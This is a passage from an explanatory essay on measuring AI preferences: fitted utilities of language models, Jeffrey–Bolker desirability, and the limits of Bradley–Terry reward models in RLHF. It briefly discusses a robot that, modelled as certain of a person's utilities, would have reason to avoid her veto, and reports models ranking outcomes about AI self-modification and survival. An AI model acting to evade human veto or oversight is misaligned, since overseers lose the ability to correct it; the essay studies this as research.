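Predicting choices that the researchers held back tests the utility function only on new pairings of familiar outcomes. A program that looked up both outcomes in a printed ranking of all 500 would fit a utility function perfectly and never choose in a circle. But it could not rank a 501st outcome, and if it were connected to a bank account, it would do nothing to bring about the outcomes at the top of its list. Easy questions also raise the score, because almost any system trained on human writing will rank the kayak above the asteroid.

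A number line can summarise a set of choices without producing them. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this problem by training linear probes, which are simple formulas, to estimate an outcome's utility from the language model's internal activity as it processes the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did, so a printed ranking is a poor analogy for what happens inside the model. But a probe can only show that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it acts.

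### Forced answers and wording

The question format also affects what researchers can find. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that it is unable to compare two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. But completeness allows ties, so an agent that is indifferent between every pair of outcomes would satisfy it without ever being decisive.

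When a pair is close, models often pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o tends to answer "A", and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". The researchers take this as a way of expressing indifference, like a person with no opinion who always ticks the first box. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better. That justifies treating these pairs as close, but it doesn't show that the outcomes are exactly equal in value, because a model that couldn't compare them would produce the same split. To distinguish equal value from an inability to compare, someone would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the split remained.

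Wording matters most for the exchange rates. In the original questions about lives, each option mentioned only the people who would be saved. A reader re-ran the study's code on GPT-4o, adding to each option that the other group would die. The implied rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same. One of the researchers replied that the questions were deliberately about two pieces of news, not about whom to save, so the new wording described different states of the world. If so, the fitted numbers can still measure how GPT-4o values each piece of news, but they don't show whose life it would save, which is what made them alarming.

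### One ranking or several

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven language models with publicly available weights. The models compared jokes, people a runaway car might kill, city populations, and isotope half-lives.

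Suppose a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in moral dilemmas. GPT-4o and two other models chose tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time, but chose tradition over stimulation only 50% of the time.

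The rule is stricter than transitivity, though, and a utility model can break it when outcomes have unequal noise. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives each outcome its own variance. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 9, 0.1 and 0.1, the model predicts A over B 63% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C only 75% of the time. These predictions break the rule even though they rank the outcomes consistently, so breaking the rule does not by itself refute the model.

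A genuine circle of preferences would contradict the formula, which always favours the outcome with the higher average. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They explain this the way later researchers explained the choices of Tversky's participants, by proposing that each answer follows one of several consistent rankings and that the ranking varies from answer to answer. In most cases, this mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The number of rankings needed depended on the model and the subject. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for the car dilemmas and about three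 for the jokes.

These rankings do not necessarily reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in another. Population is a matter of fact, so that disagreement is not a difference of values, and some of the disagreement on moral questions may also be confusion. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

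The statistical model also treats refusals as coin tosses. Language models often decline to say which person should die, or say they are picking at random. A coin toss may predict the recorded answer well enough, but a language model that declines might be following a rule against ranking people's lives, which a utility function over the victims would not capture.

### The same choice in different tasks

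When people use chatbots, value judgements usually come up in the middle of some other task rather than in standalone questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes, both in standalone questions and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 means identical. However, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and outcomes about human lives, animals and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three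 settings.

Exchange rates varied even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure needs some care, because the ratio of two utilities depends on where the zero is. Here "no change" was set to zero, and a tiny shift can greatly change the ratios of an outcome worth almost nothing on that scale. But the rate between human lives and a large sum of money also varied, by a median factor of 1.89.

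The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that a model can become more consistent within one setting without becoming more consistent between settings.

Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences change or only their guesses about what the user wants. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a typical poster would choose, as a speechwriter adopts a client's opinions. Either way, predicting the model's choices requires knowing its task. The bare question that most studies use is itself a setting, and was often an unusual one.

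### Choosing an outcome and working for it

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations as competition entries. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

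| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models also weren't already doing their best on the ordinary prompt. In a discussion of the study, *Do LLMs have desires*, one of the researchers points out that appeals to effort easily produced better writing than the ordinary prompt, while high-ranked outcomes did not.

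This is good evidence that fitted utilities don't measure what a model strives for, but weaker evidence that they don't guide its choices. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally carefully for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' measured preferences matched the advice the models gave about donations and the requests they refused. A closer test of the safety worry would give a model several ways to complete a task, each with different side effects, and check whether its utilities predict which one it chooses.

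Other researchers are trying to measure preferences in more than one way. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten standard tests from economics and checks whether the resulting preferences match those a model shows in strategic games. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then work out what weights on the possible harms would make that decision the best one. This helps separate preferences from beliefs. If a model recommends surgery too often, it may give too little weight to the harm surgery does, or overestimate how many patients have the disease.

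## Valuing events instead of whole worlds

The language models in the previous section compared short descriptions, such as a 10% fall in global poverty. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, but a fall in poverty leaves most of that open, including whether there is peace or war. Most of what people call good or bad is a partial description like this, and Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a theory of preference should start from such descriptions. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), he proposes that agents assign values to events instead of whole worlds, while still choosing by expected value.

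### Three assumptions about worlds

Demski calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". He had met it in conversation but couldn't recall anyone defending it in print. It makes three assumptions:

1. An agent's beliefs are about worlds, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences come from a utility function that gives each world a real number.
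3. The utility function is computable. Given a world, written as an endless string of ones and zeros, and a margin of error, some program prints a number within that margin of the world's utility and then stops.

Demski objects to the first assumption because it starts from the universe rather than from the agent. An agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, and a child has opinions about tables long before she hears of quarks. He would let an agent have beliefs about anything it can think about. There may then be no complete worlds, since the agent might always be able to add a detail to any description.

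Under the second assumption, if an agent cares about beauty and consciousness but its utility function takes in only particles and their positions, the function has to identify beauty and consciousness from that physical description. The assumption also leaves no room for moral doubt once all the physical facts are known. Someone who knew every physical fact about an octopus might still wonder how much its pain matters. On the reductive view, she must be unsure of some fact that she could derive from the physics. Demski avoids both problems by assigning values directly to events such as "the octopus is in pain".

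### The button that can always wait

Demski gives a counterexample to the third assumption, which seems reasonable because an agent presumably has to calculate with its utility function. In the counterexample, an agent may push a button on any day. Eventually pushing it is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. We can write each world as a string with a 0 for every day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push.

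No program can compute this utility function, even to within one point. Given the string of endless zeros, such a program would have to print a number near −10 after reading only finitely many days, say the first thousand. If the agent instead pushes the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the right answer is 10. In general, a computable utility function can't depend heavily on differences that first appear arbitrarily late.

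A defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, since it rules out a troublesome preference. She could also describe the worlds more coarsely, as "pushed" and "never pushed", which makes the function trivial to compute. But the agent sees one day at a time, so its beliefs need more detail than those two worlds contain. She could keep the detailed beliefs and use them to calculate the probability of "pushed". That repair is sensible, but it brings her close to Demski's position, because her agent now values a partial description of the world and estimates how likely it is.

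### Desirability

Demski takes his alternative from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved its central theorem soon afterwards. In their framework an event, or proposition, is anything that can be true or false, including "it rains on Friday" and "I take the train". The agent gives each event it considers possible a probability and a desirability. We can split an event p into parts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, which are different ways for p to be true, such that exactly one of them holds whenever p does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the desirability of p is then

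Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ | p) + Des(p₂)·P(p₂ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)·P(pₙ | p)

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given that p is true. An event is worth the average of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the event happens.

Suppose Maria can cycle to work, which she values at 7.7, or take the train. She values taking an on-time train at 10 and a late one at 0. If she takes the train, she expects it to be on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. Taking the train is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her, so she takes it.

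Then she thinks harder about late trains. She gets a seat on a quarter of them, which she values at 6, and stands on the rest, which she values at −6. A late train is therefore worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × (−6) = −3, not 0. If she accepts the new figure, taking the train is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3) = 7.4, and she should cycle. Or she could decide that −6 was too low for standing. If standing is worth −2, a late train is worth 0 and taking the train is still worth 8. She can use the formula to see that her numbers conflict, but not to decide which one to change.

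Maria never values a complete world. A late train with a seat is still an uncertain prospect, and she can split it further if the details matter. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the agent starts with utilities for outcomes and calculates expected utilities from them. Jeffrey's theory has only one kind of value, desirability, and every desirability is already an expectation. Anyone with an ordinary utility function can still use his framework, because an event's desirability can be the expected utility of the worlds in which it happens. The framework drops only the requirement that the agent have a utility function over worlds.

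### What the axioms still require

Bolker's theorem gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences between events fit this formula. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must satisfy two new axioms. Because completeness is required, the framework as it stands doesn't cover an agent that can't compare two events.

The first, Averaging, requires "p or q" to lie between p and q in value when the two can't both happen. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a more recent defence of the framework, illustrates this with two museums in Los Angeles. Someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty should rank "one or the other" between the two. Averaging partly fills the role of independence but is weaker, and the Encyclopedia notes that it doesn't directly conflict with the Allais choices.

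The second axiom, Impartiality, concerns probability. Suppose p and q are equally good and can't both happen, and r is better than either and incompatible with both. If "p or r" is exactly as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally likely. If p were less likely than q, r would make up a larger share of the probability of "p or r" than of "q or r", so "p or r" would be better. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever r we use. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom is "there because we need it" to derive the result.

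Unlike Savage's axioms, these allow two probability functions to fit the same preferences even when they disagree about which of two events is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from choices dislike this, and the Encyclopedia suggests that it may be a main reason why they have largely ignored Jeffrey. But to get a unique probability function, Savage requires preferences over every way of pairing states with consequences. *Subjective Naturalism* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent doesn't need a preference about such an act. Its own choices are also ordinary events in the framework, so it can have beliefs about what it will do.

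### Updating without seeing the end

Jeffrey's agent can handle the button. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pushing, 1/4 to pushing on day 1, 1/8 to pushing on day 2, and so on. After each day without a push, it rules out that day and rescales the remaining probabilities.

| Days without a push | Probability of ever pushing | Desirability of its situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
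| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

Computing each row takes only a few lines of arithmetic, although no program could compute the utility of every complete world. "I push the button today" is always worth 10, so the agent pushes it immediately.

Valuing events looks much closer to what a learning system can do than valuing whole worlds. A chess player judges a position without picturing every game that could follow, and revises the judgement after the next move. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. That seems plausible as psychology, but the experiments with gambles in the previous section can't settle the question, because the number that fits someone's choices about $5 million could be either the utility of an outcome or the desirability of the event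 of winning the money.

Keeping thousands of such numbers consistent can still be very hard. Demski therefore prefers a looser version based on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone can prove or refute them. The agent may revise its expectations freely, as long as nobody can too easily find a set of bets that guarantees it a loss.

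Such an agent can make serious mistakes. If waiting brings some benefit, it might put off pushing the button forever, believing every morning that it will push it soon. Its beliefs would be coherent, but the people who built it might strongly object. Demski counts this as an alignment problem and leaves open how the builders could give the agent feedback that prevents it.

### When a category breaks down

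Reductive utility also runs into difficulty when the agent's picture of the world changes. If its utility function applies to arrangements of particles and it then learns that the world consists of fields, the function has nothing to apply to. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. It can also happen to everyday concepts. For most of history, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so "keep the patient alive" was clear enough. Ventilators let a heart keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors had to decide what they had been trying to preserve.

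Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. When an agent moves from a coarse model of the world to a finer one, a concept from the old model can carry over in more than one way. He calls a new rule a refactoring of an old one if the two agree on every case the old model covered. "Preserve heartbeat" and "preserve brain function" are both refactorings of "keep the patient alive". A value splinters when several natural refactorings disagree about the new cases. This is similar to several utility functions fitting the same training data, except that here the vocabulary has changed too.

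Armstrong wants researchers to study these transitions directly, without first looking for a perfect final model. He observes that people start with moral rules of thumb and extend them as they learn more. He regards Demski's approach as similar in spirit, and valuing events does make the change less drastic. A hospital's AI system could keep its value for "the patient is alive" and add the two finer descriptions as parts of it, without rebuilding its preferences from physics.

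But Jeffrey's formula doesn't determine the values of the new parts. Suppose the system counts anyone with a heartbeat as alive, values "the patient is alive" at 10, and learns that 1% of such patients have no brain function. It could value both groups at 10. It could also value patients with brain function at 10.1 and those without it at 0.1, since 0.99 × 10.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 is also 10. Both assignments are coherent, but they could lead to opposite decisions about a ventilator.

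### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, agrees that changing concepts are a problem. In her review of Demski's post, she argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker framework is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving it. She says it isn't sufficient because a solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change the propositions' desirability, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hopes that logical induction will supply all this, but Kosoy thinks he hasn't shown that it can. The hospital example supports her view, and so does Bolker's theorem, which assumes that all the propositions are given from the start.

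To show that the framework isn't necessary, she points to a theory that keeps utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes agents whose hypotheses cover both computations and physical states, and each hypothesis may describe the physical states in its own terms. The bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe runs. If the agent's utility depends on those computations, its utility function can still apply after a change of physics. Infra-Bayesian theory replaces the single probability distribution with a set of them, so the agent judges an option by its worst case over that set rather than by an ordinary expected value.

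Kosoy acknowledges that the monotonicity principle is a serious caveat. Under this principle, roughly, the agent can never consider it bad for an additional computation to run, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent suffering. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) offers new definitions intended to remove this restriction. Even if these definitions work, someone still has to specify which computations matter, and that could be as hard as specifying what matters about a patient.

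Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also supports Kosoy, because it doesn't require outcomes to be physical configurations. A designer can define utility over patients and their health, and let the system learn whatever physics it needs to predict them. Demski's first two objections therefore count against defining utility over physical configurations, not against utility functions in general.

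Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, or that events make them manageable. In her version of the button example, coin flips choose a random computer program on the first day, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. Simulating any given day is easy. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. "Someone pushes the button" is still worth 10, but the desirability of the agent's overall situation depends on that probability, so no program can compute it to arbitrary precision either. Demski's agent avoids this problem because he gave it beliefs that make the probability easy to compute.

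An agent could still act on a rough estimate of Chaitin's constant, but it would need a theory of good estimation in addition to Jeffrey's axioms. Demski has since conceded that he set up a "false dichotomy" by combining three separate points: beliefs can apply to events, values can too, and uncomputable utilities look less strange once values apply to events. Kosoy's example mainly weakens the third point. The other two still give designers a reason to let a system compare two options without first assigning a utility to every possible universe.

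## Learning a single score from comparisons

Chatbot developers use people's comparisons of single answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the chatbot to get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known problem is that a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the score, but a single score can also misrepresent people's preferences even among the kinds of answers they compared.

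### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

where exp(x) is the number 2.718… raised to the power x. If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first answer. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The Thurstonian model works in much the same way, with a slightly different curve.

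A program uses the formula to estimate the scores from the raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose a, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1. With many answers, the program adjusts all the scores together to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A neural network usually computes each score from the answer's text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

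As with Thurstonian utilities, the gap measures how reliably raters choose one answer over the other, not how much is at stake. If 99% of raters prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is about 4.6. If 73% prefer the safer of two medical answers, the gap is only about 1, even though the choice matters far more.

This is still the standard method. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model as central to the success of language models. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

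### Raters who differ for unrecorded reasons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model never receives. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users have high incomes and no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. For the others, the grant may decide whether they can afford college. Suppose the chatbot can offer three kinds of advice, with these utilities:

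| | Essay tips | Campus tours | Pell Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income users (80%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-income users (20%) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average utility | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average chance of winning a comparison | 90% | 40% | 20% |

The Pell Grant has the highest average utility, but essay tips win the most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons of every pair, the fitted scores rank the answers by their average chance of winning. Voting theorists call this average, shown in the last row, the Borda count. The chatbot therefore learns to give essay tips, and the grant gets the lowest score of the three.

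More comparisons from the same users wouldn't show which option has the highest average utility. Suppose the grant is worth 4 to low-income users instead of 20. Its average utility falls to 0.8, so essay tips now have the highest average, but every user still makes the same choices. No method that uses only those choices can tell the two cases apart. It would also need a way to compare one person's utility with another's, as Ann and Ben did when they had to pick a city. Even then, average utility isn't necessarily the right target, because it can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

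The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to either alternative, but B wins with a Borda count of 70% to A's 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won. The majority could also make A win by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 40%. Raters who understand the system therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

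When hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the scores still rank answers by average utility. This ranking can fail when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers, as in the grant example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, so that the range is wide where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The data given to the reward models did not include which instruction each rater had followed. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

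| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both kinds of data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same range, judged pessimistically | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic rule judges each answer by the 1st percentile of the range of scores the model predicts for it. The improvement comes from this caution, since predicting a range without the rule did worse than predicting a single score. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

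This remedy still uses a utility function and tries to fit a better one, since the pessimistic rule gives each answer one number. The rule would still rank the Pell Grant answer last, because users disagree most about it. The range is more useful there as a warning of that disagreement. A developer who notices it could ask users about their income and fit a separate score for each income group.

### Preferences that form a circle

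Three groups of raters can produce the same circular preferences as the woman whose ranking changed with her mood. Suppose a third of raters care most about accuracy and rank three answers A, B, C, a third care about clarity and rank them B, C, A, and the rest want brevity and rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No scores can reproduce these majorities, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

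Liu and colleagues prove that scores can match the majority's choice in every pair if and only if there is no such circle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. But for this second result, they assume that raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which every order is possible. Nearly all real raters reject some answers, such as gibberish, so this result doesn't show how common circles are in practice.

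The available measurements of circular preferences cover AI judges, which developers can use in place of human raters. In comparisons of long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found circular preferences at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If Chawla and colleagues are right that these come from mixing several consistent rankings, a single AI judge can cause the same problem as a divided group of people.

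Researchers often test alternatives on circles they have built themselves. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and used a different quality for each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) added a fourth answer that beat the other three. Models that looked at both answers together first learned to recognize the best one, which brought them to 75% accuracy, and then learned the circle, although one model with too few dimensions never did. These experiments show that a model can learn circles, but not that it often needs to. In such datasets, anyone who recorded which quality each comparison used could fit a separate score for each quality. The circle would disappear, but someone would then have to decide how much each quality counts.

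### Playing against every rival

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a network that takes two answers together as input and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This network can represent circular preferences, but it doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give when each one loses to another.

To settle this, they treat the choice as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer and tries to maximize the chance that people prefer its answer to the other's. The chatbot should use the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

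π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π over π′)

Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and no rival can beat such a policy more than half the time on average. In the circle, a policy that always gives A loses to C two thirds of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any rival. For example, against a rival that always gives A, it wins half the time when it gives A, a third of the time when it gives B and two thirds of the time when it gives C, which averages to a half.

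The mixture also responds less sharply to small changes among the raters. Suppose the accuracy group makes up 34% of raters and the other two groups 33% each. A then has a slightly higher score, so a chatbot trained purely to maximize the score always gives A. If one rater in a hundred moves from accuracy to clarity, it always gives B instead. The Nash policy goes from giving A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time to 34%, 34% and 32%. In practice, developers penalize a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which makes the switch less abrupt. Munos and colleagues think that a mixture represents a divided population better. That seems right when someone asks for a poem, but less so when a patient asks whether two drugs are safe together.

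But Nash learning doesn't help the low-income students. A majority prefers essay tips to each of the other two kinds of advice, so the Nash policy always gives essay tips. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares methods by how much average utility they can lose in the worst case, and finds that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee while RLHF does worse. Even the best guarantee allows some loss, because comparisons alone don't show how much people care.

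This remedy abandons a utility function over answers, because an answer's success depends on the answers it competes with. The evidence that it produces better chatbots is still limited. In a test on summaries, a large language model chose summaries from the best Nash-trained version over those from an RLHF version about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend this result to show that their method is better, since the two versions relied on different learned models.

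*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) offers another algorithm for finding the equilibrium, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the pairwise comparisons but replaces the game with gradual refinement, in which the system moves from its current answer to one that people tend to prefer. All three are research proposals, and RLHF is still the method they are meant to improve on.

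### Making people choose

Every rater in the circle had a clear ranking, but other raters may not. Someone comparing a thorough answer with a kind one may think neither is better, without thinking they are exactly equal, and still have to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what a learning system would infer from such choices.

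They suppose that she has two utility functions, here one for thoroughness and one for kindness, and can't compare two answers when the functions rank them differently. If she has to choose anyway, she gives thoroughness a weight w and kindness a weight 1 − w, and w varies a little from one choice to the next. Say the thorough answer has a thoroughness of 4 and a kindness of 0, and the kind answer has the reverse. She picks the thorough answer whenever w is above 0.5. If w averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, that happens about 84% of the time. When one answer is better in both respects, she picks it every time.

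She has made no mistakes by her own standards. But if a system models her with one utility function, she seems to prefer the thorough answer and to choose wrongly 16% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in general, choices made with a slightly varying w resemble those of someone who has one utility function and makes errors. They also prove that the apparent errors are larger when the two utility functions conflict.

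This could weaken human supervision. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the assistance game, in which a robot can act immediately, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person veto it. If the robot is certain of the person's utility function and thinks she sometimes chooses wrongly, it will expect better results from deciding by itself. Designers who force her to choose therefore give the robot a reason to avoid her veto.

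If she can instead report that two options are incomparable, and the robot learns both utility functions, then no other action is better than deferring to her. The robot still might not defer, because another action may be neither better nor worse. The argument also depends heavily on how certain the robot is of her utilities. If it is suitably unsure, it may defer even when she seems to make mistakes, so better estimates of uncertainty could solve part of the problem while keeping a single utility function. The result is a proof about one assumed way of choosing, not an experiment with people.

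The full remedy replaces the single utility function with several functions that have no fixed exchange rate between them. According to Benavoli and colleagues, developers still generally collect preference data by making raters choose, which they say leaves current alignment methods "flawed from the start".

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Robots and software agents act in many steps, so raters often compare short segments of behavior. Most methods assume that raters prefer the segment with the larger total reward, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference into a probability. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge segments by regret, which is how far each decision falls short of the best one available:

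regret = sum over the steps of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can still get from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest total it can get if it first takes action a.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a delivery game. A vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose two vehicles start ten moves from the destination. One drives three moves towards it, and the other drives three moves away and picks up a coin.

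| | Towards the destination | Away, with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | −3 | −2 |
| Best reward still available | 43 | 37 |
| Best possible total | 40 | 35 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

If raters add up rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 73% will prefer the vehicle with the coin. If they judge by regret, it predicts that 99% will prefer the other vehicle. Suppose they judge by regret, but the learning system assumes they add up rewards. To fit their choices, the system might assign coins a negative reward, and a vehicle trained on that reward might avoid a coin lying directly in its path. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the 2022 study found that regret predicted people's choices better and led to more accurate reward functions.

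The researchers also ran their own experiments, reported in a 2026 version of the paper, in which they tried to change how people compare segments instead of changing the model. All participants first learned the game's true rewards, so the researchers could check what a system learned from the participants' choices.

| What the researchers changed | Target | People in the steered group | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the system learn a better reward function? |
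|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's total or regret | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No, a worse one |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Total reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
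| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, but their results include one exception. They suspect it arose because people were tired from learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game. Even so, in the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's preferences better than the total-reward model fitted trained people's preferences, which is further evidence that regret is closer to how people naturally judge.

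Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider how good the vehicle's situation was at the end of each segment, including any luck in the tunnels. But the clearest effect was that people's choices moved towards regret, which ignores that luck.

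Both approaches keep the utility function. The regret model changes the assumed link between rewards and choices, while steering changes people's choices to match whichever link the system assumes. Steering seems safest when people already know what they value, as in a game with fixed rewards. If raters work out their values as they compare, a new question could change those values as well as how they express them. The researchers also excluded "can't tell" responses, which may have removed any segments that people found incomparable from the data.

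For most chatbots, the choice between regret and total reward makes little difference so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that raters usually compare single answers, for which the two models largely coincide, and that, as far as they know, developers do not yet widely use comparisons of whole conversations. But the way developers ask for comparisons already matters. The researchers cite studies in which people overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would train an AI system.

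## Acting on learned preferences outside the training data

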